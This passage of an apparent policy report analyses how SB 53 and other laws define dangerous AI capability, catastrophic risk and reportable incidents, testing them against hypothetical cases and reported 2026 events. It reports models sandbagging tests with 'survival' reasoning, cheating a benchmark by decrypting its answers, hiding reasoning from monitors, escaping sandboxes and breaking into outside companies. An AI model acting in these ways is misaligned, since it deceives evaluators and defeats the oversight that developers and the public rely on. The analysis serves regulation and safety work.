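The version of SB 53 that the Assembly considered in July 2025 had a separate definition of "dangerous capability" as the "capacity" of a foundation model to do any of four things (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). By September the legislature had removed the term and moved a revised list into the definition of catastrophic risk. In its later analysis, the committee describes this as "collapsing" one definition into the other and includes it among changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns.

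| Subject | July 2025: what a model has the capacity to do | Enacted law: what a model does in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Give expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Conduct or assist in one | Carry one out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Commit murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
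| Loss of control | Evade the control of its large developer or user | Evade the control of its frontier developer or user |

The change was substantive. A developer could test a model for the July capabilities before releasing it, and the result would not depend on how anyone later used the model. The enacted definition also requires a forecast of whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to very large-scale harm by doing one of the listed things.

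The cyber item also became much narrower. The operative definition now covers only attacks that the model carries out more or less alone. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital network, directing it at every step. In July, the ability to help them would have been a dangerous capability, but the attack seems to fall outside the enacted list because people were supervising the model throughout. Many summaries still describe SB 53 as covering AI-enabled cyberattacks in general, and the legislature's own findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking".

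The enacted law still uses the word "capabilities". Under the text in AGORA, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds are levels of ability at which the company applies extra safeguards, but the law doesn't specify them. In July the committee had proposed making developers disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The final law instead requires summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results.

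There is a reasonable case for this approach. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* points out that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies. A numerical threshold written into SB 53 in 2025 might well have been useless by late 2026. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which government bodies can check.

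The drawback is that California law has no single standard for whether a model is dangerously capable. Each large frontier developer sets its own standard in its framework and can revise it. The developer must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law doesn't seem to require publication before the change takes effect.

### What "expert-level assistance" means

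Only the weapons item on California's list specifies a level of skill. Anyone designing a test for that level would have to settle several questions the statute leaves open, even though the level sounds measurable.

Comparing a model's abilities with an expert's depends on which expert and which task are chosen. A virologist, a chemical engineer and a retired weapons scientist know different things, and experts in the same field vary a great deal. Tasks also have many parts. Creating and releasing a biological weapon involves obtaining materials, growing an organism, fixing experiments that fail and producing a usable quantity. A model that is excellent at one of these steps might be useless at the next.

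Third, a definition needs a comparison, because a model that recites a textbook gives the user little that a library wouldn't. California deals with this in part by excluding the risk from information that people can already find in "substantially similar form" in a public source other than a foundation model. This exclusion works well for a recipe but less well for advice on why a particular experiment failed. A patient reader might piece the same advice together from twenty papers, and the statute doesn't say whether that would count as "substantially similar".

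OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how much these choices affect the result. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software, released in February 2026. OpenAI gave the model and several of its predecessors laboratory problems and compared some of the scores with those of human scientists.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Result |
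|---|---|---|---|
| Faults introduced into commonly published lab protocols | 108, with short written answers | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of lab experience: median 42%, consensus 54% | All models scored below both figures |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 350 | Median expert in the field: 22.1% | All models scored above the median |
| Faults in unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves | 156, from 52 protocols | 12 experts with PhDs: 80th percentile 36.4% | GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as two predecessors |

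On these numbers, GPT-5.3-Codex is above expert level in virology and below it at repairing published protocols. OpenAI also defined "expert" differently from row to row. In virology it used the median expert, who got nearly four in five questions wrong, but for the unpublished protocols it used a score that only the top fifth of experts reached. These choices are defensible for a company's internal tests, but in court the prosecution and the defence could each cite a row that supported their case.

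The tests measure what a model knows, but the statute is about assistance, which depends on what a person can do with the model's help. A model could outscore virologists on a written test and still not help a novice enough to complete a month of lab work. To measure assistance, researchers would have to give some novices access to the model and others only the internet, assign both groups the same harmless substitute for the real laboratory task, and compare how many succeeded.

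The companies' own definitions focus on who receives help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for this kind of danger in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's covered help that is meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021 and that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's covered significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and included obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as making one. Google DeepMind's covered help to actors with low or medium resources that would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

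A model could cross one of these thresholds but not another. If it helped a biology graduate grow a known pathogen but could not help release it, it might well cross OpenAI's threshold and fall short of Anthropic's. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on an estimate of the resulting harm. None of the three quite matches California's phrase. Clear, patient instruction at the level of an undergraduate course could be what a novice needs, but it would be odd to call it expert-level.

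OpenAI's use of 2021 as its baseline resembles California's exclusion, which disregards information available only from other foundation models. Both keep the comparison from shifting as AI improves. Without such a rule, each new model could look harmless because the previous one already gave the same help.

### How a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's document on severe risks. OpenAI defines a "High" model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do so by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, or by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", a term that security engineers could easily interpret differently.

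OpenAI therefore relies on three sets of tests with pass marks. The first consists of professional-level hacking puzzles. In the second, the model has to find and exploit known flaws in web applications, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. In the third, the Cyber Range, the model has to carry out a complete operation on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, where a pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts.

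The model reached all three pass marks, but OpenAI did not conclude that it had High capability. The company considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and are tidier than real ones. It said it was applying the safeguards for High capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, solved 100%. The newer model did better on OpenAI's own Cyber Range, passing ten of the eleven scenarios that both models attempted, compared with seven for the older one. Irregular ran the two models with different software around them, which may partly explain why the older model did better in its test. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges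 in a separate Irregular test of multi-stage attacks.

Treating the model as High was probably the right decision, because a needless safeguard does much less harm than a missing one. But "we cannot rule it out" is an awkward basis for a legal category, because a cautious company may take on duties that a less careful rival with the same test results avoids. These reversals are also a problem for the EU's definition, which assumes that someone can identify the most advanced models.

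### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High soon led to an accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, so failing to apply a promised safeguard could violate state law.

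OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, these safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

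Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also said the company couldn't prove its claim about autonomy, because OpenAI's previous model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxy tests and expert judgment. Its system card describes the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", but improvement does not establish that the model reached a threshold. Irregular's testers found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and they had to restart it.

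The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If a case reached court, a judge would have to interpret a sentence OpenAI wrote about an ability it says it can't definitively measure. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but on its face this exemption doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

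Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI's defence suggests that even this standard can be hard to enforce, because vague wording makes it harder to prove that a company broke its promise. The law therefore gives companies some incentive to write vague thresholds rather than precise ones, and a treaty that referred to company frameworks would have the same weakness.

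### When a model suspects a test

Any capability threshold depends on tests, and recent models often detect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

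That was an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will deceive its developer when it has the chance. A model that suspects it is being tested is a serious problem for these evaluations, because it may behave differently than it usually would. The LessWrong essay *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

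The 96% figure measures how often the thought came up but doesn't show whether the model then behaved differently, or in which direction. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure that comes closer to showing this. Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed.

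A model can't fake an ability that it lacks. If it breaks into a simulated network, that shows it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In January 2026 the law firm CMS summarised AISI's findings in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*. AISI had found that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. Within weeks OpenAI's system card reported evidence from Apollo Research that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its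 deployment.

This matters most when a company uses low scores to rule out a danger. OpenAI did so when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it sets at the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. There is no evidence that the model sandbagged on those tests. But Apollo's finding makes any such conclusion less certain, and the 96% figure suggests that newer models may often have the suspicion that could prompt sandbagging.

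Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch it, but that may be getting less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

High scores can mislead if the model cheats. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers and decrypt its data instead of solving the problems, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. A good score obtained that way would overstate the model's research ability, though it might show some hacking skill.

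Refusals raise a further problem because they don't show whether the model could have done the task. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards in simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can do. The model refused in 64% of all episodes, and AISI excluded those from its results. In the most weakly protected sandbox, the model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, it escaped in only about 16% of all episodes there. The 16% is the better measure of what the model would do if asked, but the 45% is the better measure of its capability.

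OpenAI instead counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in biology, so that refusals don't hide an ability. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. With a threshold of 60%, the model would be below it under the first method and above it under the other two. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies which method to use.

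## Defining catastrophic harm

California's definition of catastrophic risk combines a short list of things a model might do with a minimum amount of harm. New York and Illinois have copied it, and two federal proposals from 2026 reuse most of it, so American regulation of frontier AI largely depends on this definition.

### California's definition, clause by clause

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

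1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer will "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss.
4. The harm arises from "a single incident".
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or one of four listed crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.
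6. None of three exclusions applies.

SB 53 doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the risk. A court would probably consider what a reasonable developer could have anticipated, but there are few frontier developers, and they disagree about what their models might do. The law also gives no probability at which a risk becomes material.

"Materially contribute" is a looser standard than "cause". A model could contribute materially to an attack that would have happened anyway, for instance by making it quicker or deadlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the first version of New York's RAISE Act had a stricter test, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That test is hard to meet when only a tiny fraction of users would attempt the misuse. California's wording can cover such cases, but a court would have to decide how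 much help is material.

The casualty count adds the dead and the seriously injured together, and exactly 50 is not enough. SB 53 doesn't define a serious injury.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so data and cryptocurrency probably count. A fall in the value of equity, such as a drop in a company's share price, does not. Lost business is harder to classify. If a cyberattack closed a large port for two weeks and cost shippers $3 billion in sales, but destroyed and stole nothing, a lawyer could argue that nobody's property was damaged or lost. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered more of these losses.

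The first exclusion, for information that people can already find elsewhere, mainly affects the weapons clause. The second covers risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military lawfully uses a model in an operation that kills hundreds of people, the risk of those deaths is not catastrophic under California's definition. The exclusion doesn't extend to other governments, so the same operation by the French army could count. Any state negotiating a treaty would presumably want the same exemption, and the right to decide what is lawful under its own law.

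The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". It adds almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. The law can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from a model below the compute threshold, even though the developer has no duty to assess that danger in its framework.

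### Errors in the summaries

Many summaries describe the casualty threshold as 50 deaths, leaving out injuries. For example, the headline of *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026), an article about a federal proposal with the same threshold, refers to a model "poised to kill more than 50 people". The omission makes the threshold look much higher than it is, since many disasters injure far more people than they kill.

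Other errors are less obvious. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the number as "50 or more" and lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four separate alternatives, although the statute requires the conduct and the large-scale harm to occur together. On the Forum's reading, a model that escaped a test environment would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes a risk that a model "will result in" the harm, which replaces the statute's contribution standard with something closer to causation.

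These errors show how easily a paraphrase can change the definition's meaning, even when specialists write it in the original language. They are not evidence that the definition is vague, because the enacted text is clear on all of these points.

### Where the numbers came from

The threshold changed several times in under two years.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial harm | Can separate events count together? |
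|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not addressed |
| California SB 53, earlier text of 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Only within "a single incident" |
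| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Only within "a single incident" |

The wording of the earlier SB 53 appears in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The later texts dropped SB 1047's catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity.

California's legislators broadened the definition between the earlier text and the final one by halving the casualty threshold. They also narrowed it by removing "scheme, or course of conduct" and by limiting the cyberattack clause to attacks without human supervision.

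Nobody seems to have explained publicly why SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people or $1 billion. The bill's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they don't justify the numbers. The closest thing to a reason is in a policy framework published in June, in which Anthropic (2026) recommended California's definition as "consistent with existing US state law". On this reasoning, the numbers are attractive because a legislature has already adopted them. The compute threshold of 10^26 spread in much the same way.

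SB 53's two thresholds, 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage, are roughly consistent. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million in cost-benefit analyses of safety rules. But SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, while regulators value most injuries at far less. There is no sign that any drafter did this calculation.

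A number can be useful even if it is arbitrary, as most speed limits are, but the lack of a reason for it matters more in a negotiation. If another government proposed 500 people instead of 50, American diplomats would find little in California's legislative record to justify the lower number.

### The EU's systemic risk

Besides the harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society already described, the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This means it can spread from the developer, through the businesses that build on the model, to the people those businesses serve. An explanatory recital gives examples including the disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. The definition sets no numerical threshold for harm, does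 not list specific conduct and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

Suppose thousands of European employers screen job applicants with software built on the same model, and the model consistently marks women down. California's definition would not cover this harm, because nobody dies and no property is damaged. In the EU it could be a systemic risk, because it affects fundamental rights across a whole market. The developer would argue that a much weaker model could discriminate just as badly, so the risk is not "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

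The EU's definition does better on the third test of definability because it covers serious harms that kill nobody and destroy nothing, of which there are many. It does worse on the first because careful readers could disagree about whether an effect on society was "significant" and could not settle it by counting. Inside the EU, the Commission can take a position and the Court of Justice can overrule it. Governments with different views on free speech would find it much harder to agree when a model's output harms a fundamental right.

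### A biological attack

California's definition is easier to test against particular cases. Suppose a man with a biology degree spends six months planning an attack with a frontier model's help. The model works out why his cultures keep dying, and he releases a bacterium in a railway station. Four people die, 30 need intensive care, and another 200 spend a night in hospital and recover.

Counting only injuries that need intensive care as serious gives a total of 34 people, which is below the threshold, while counting any that need a night in hospital gives 234, which is above it. Everyone agrees on the medical facts, but SB 53 doesn't specify which injuries count as serious.

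The parties would also dispute the model's role. The state might argue that he would have given up without the model's advice. The company might answer that the same advice was in published papers, so the exclusion for public information applies. If the model had only helped him choose the station and the time of day, they could also dispute whether this was "expert-level assistance" in the release of a weapon.

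Even so, California's definition handles this case fairly well. The case is plainly a single incident involving a biological weapon. Investigators could read his conversations with the model and ask microbiologists how much the model helped him.

### Many small frauds

Suppose a criminal sets up an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with little supervision, and tells it to make money. The agent writes to people while posing as their bank and persuades 400,000 of them to send it an average of $3,000. The total, $1.2 billion, is above the financial threshold. The definition includes "theft by false pretense", and the criminal never looks at the messages, so there is arguably no meaningful human oversight.

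The phrase "a single incident" is the obstacle, because the victims would probably describe 400,000 separate incidents. The frauds would clearly have formed one "scheme, or course of conduct" under the earlier text. A court comparing the two versions could reasonably conclude that the legislature removed those words to exclude cases like this.

The whole campaign could arguably count as a single incident, because one instruction to one agent started all the thefts. SB 53 also provides that courts should construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. But if the criminal had started a new agent every week for a year, and each had stolen $23 million, even a liberal reading would struggle to produce a single incident, although the victims would have lost the same amount.

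The human oversight requirement could exclude the case too. If the criminal checked the agent's results every week and adjusted its script, the state would have to show that this supervision was not "meaningful". A fraudster who supervises his agent well would therefore fall outside a definition that might cover a less careful one.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

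The thieves prepared for five months, according to Binance's incident report, as summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They interviewed him for a job at a fake company, then gave him a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets, the software that holds and transfers the coins. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

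The amount stolen is well over the threshold. Investigators and crypto companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by November 3, which still leaves about $3.45 billion. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, and most readers would probably treat the theft as a single incident despite the long preparation.

The definition also requires a frontier model. If the model behind the AI tool was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the theft would fall outside the definition, however much the thieves took.

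Even if it was a frontier model, readers could disagree about whether its conduct qualifies. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The thieves seem to have directed this one throughout, which would exclude it. But the law doesn't specify whose oversight matters. If only the legitimate operator's oversight matters, a hijacked tool has none, and the attack could count. Treating the thieves' direction as oversight is the more natural reading, because the clause seems to be aimed at models that act on their own.

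It is similarly unclear whether the clause on evading control applies. Binance lost control of its tool because thieves took control of it, not necessarily because the model evaded anything. The thieves could be considered the model's user, in which case it did what its user wanted.

Accounts of the theft also differ on how much the AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the theft on employees "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the company's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Both accounts could be consistent with a "material" contribution, since an event can have several such contributions. A court would need to know whether the thieves could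 have taken over the two developers' systems without the tool and, if so, how much longer it would have taken.

The theft probably falls outside California's definition, although the loss was more than six times the financial threshold. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have come much closer to covering it, because it included assisting in a cyberattack among the dangerous capabilities. The narrower wording is a mistake if the legislature wanted to prevent very large losses in which AI plays a part, since such a loss fell outside the definition within a year of its taking effect, but it is reasonable if the legislature wanted to address only models that attack on their own, because this was a conventional theft that used one new tool.

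### Counting harm and forecasting it

These cases all concern harm that has already happened, but SB 53 mostly applies the definition to harm that might happen. A large frontier developer must assess catastrophic risks before it releases a model, when there is no attacker, victim or record to examine.

For the biological case, the developer would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how likely each would be to succeed with the model's help, and how likely without it. Suppose it thinks that 20 people a year will seriously try, and that the model raises each one's chance of harming more than 50 people from 0.1% to 0.5%. The model then adds roughly

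20 × (0.5% − 0.1%) = 8% a year

to the chance of such an attack, or about 1 in 12. If only two people will try, it adds 0.8%, or 1 in 125. Nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten, and the developer's tests of the model cannot supply it. Two competent teams could therefore reach very different answers about the same model, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether 8%, 0.8% or neither is "material".

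The definition also ignores how far a harm would exceed the threshold. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 100 deaths on average, while a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that injures 60 amounts to six injuries. A developer might reasonably consider only the second risk material because the first is so unlikely, even though the first is worse on average.

The casualty and dollar figures therefore pass the second test of definability, that somebody can measure the facts, only after the event. Before the event, applying a definition based on "material risk" means estimating how likely the harm is to reach those figures, and that estimate is mostly guesswork.

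Judging a forecast after a disaster has its own difficulty, because people tend to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened. SB 53's good-faith exemption for statements about risk partly protects companies from this. (One of the law's definitions of a reportable incident depends on a catastrophic risk having "materialized", so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen might not meet it.)

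### The federal proposals

In California, the definition mainly determines what companies must assess and publish. Two federal proposals would also use it, or a similar one, to decide when the government can stop a model.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, OpenAI's blueprint for federal law does not define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The Institute also criticised the blueprint's plan to have a federal body work out the missing evaluation methods later, together with the companies it would evaluate.

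The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill keeps California's harm threshold, causal wording, single-incident requirement and exclusions, but its weapons clause also covers a "cyber weapon", and the model's assistance no longer has to be expert-level as long as it is "not publicly available".

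Dropping "expert-level" removes one of the hardest phrases to test, but the replacement could exclude some dangerous models. If a rival company has released a model that gives the same help to anyone who downloads it, that help is arguably publicly available, so a new model that is just as dangerous would fall outside the weapons clause. California avoids this by disregarding information that people can get only from other foundation models. The FRONTIER Act repeats that rule in its exclusions but not in the weapons clause.

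The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

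The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so a model that somebody might misuse in three years could pose a "present" risk today. The word "imminent" therefore adds very little if read literally, though a court might well require more than a present possibility of harm.

The bill would also require the largest developers to have outside verifiers assess whether the developers have reduced risk to an acceptable level, which it defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for comparing, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic. A federal official could raise but not lower the compute and financial thresholds that determine who is covered, and could not change the harm threshold.

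On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As reported, this list is shorter than California's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and several crimes.

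The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

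Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would limit what state legislatures and courts could do about catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI thought a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and models that escape containment, but was much weaker overall.

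Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that, by setting this threshold, the draft would let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". This criticism is partly unfair, because a threshold for an emergency power doesn't make smaller harms lawful.

But the same number has a different effect in the draft than in SB 53. In SB 53, it determines what a company must write about, so setting it too high leaves some dangers undocumented. The draft uses it to decide whether the government can act, and a dangerous model may stay on the market if the threshold is too high. If evaluators found that a model was likely to cause 40 serious injuries, the Commerce Department could not use the draft's procedure to block it. What other authorities could do would depend on how courts read the limits on their powers.

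The imminence requirement could matter even more than the number. In the biological case, a developer might know that its model could help someone carry out an attack but not know of anyone planning one. The risk would be foreseeable, but a judge might decide that it was not imminent until the man began preparing, and nobody else would see him do so.

Anthropic first responded that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. Neither statement, as reported, explained the figure of 50.

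## The AI break-ins of 2026 as a test of the incident definitions

California's definition of a critical safety incident had its first serious test less than seven months after SB 53 took effect. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a later lawsuit against OpenAI, describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of AI agents acting together. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

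*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within days. In September, the Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

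### California's four kinds of incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, an event qualifies if it fits any of four clauses:

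1. Weights: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control: a developer's loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

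The duty does not depend on whether OpenAI had released the models. It applies to incidents involving any of a developer's frontier models, and the report has to state whether the incident was associated with internal use. The models must exceed the compute threshold, however, so a new model partway through training might not count yet.

The weights clause doesn't apply, because the agents broke into another company's computers and the published accounts don't describe anyone taking OpenAI's weights. The clause is also strange. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the theft would be reportable under this clause only if it led to a physical injury, which might happen years later or never.

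The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The attack seems to have involved both, and the state calls it "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint. But no account suggests that the harm came near the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

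The more natural reading is that a risk of large-scale harm "materializes" when that harm occurs. A lawyer could argue instead that the risk materialized as soon as the agents did what made the models dangerous, so that any resulting harm counts, however small.

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, though the Attorney General uses that phrase for what happened at OpenAI. The only reason the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable under the loss-of-control clause is that nobody was injured, and that depended largely on whose computers the agents reached. If they had broken into a hospital's network and a patient had come to harm because the staff couldn't open her records, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even though its models would have behaved the same way and its controls would have failed the same way. The injury wouldn't have to be serious, and even a broken finger would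 be enough.

### The deception clause

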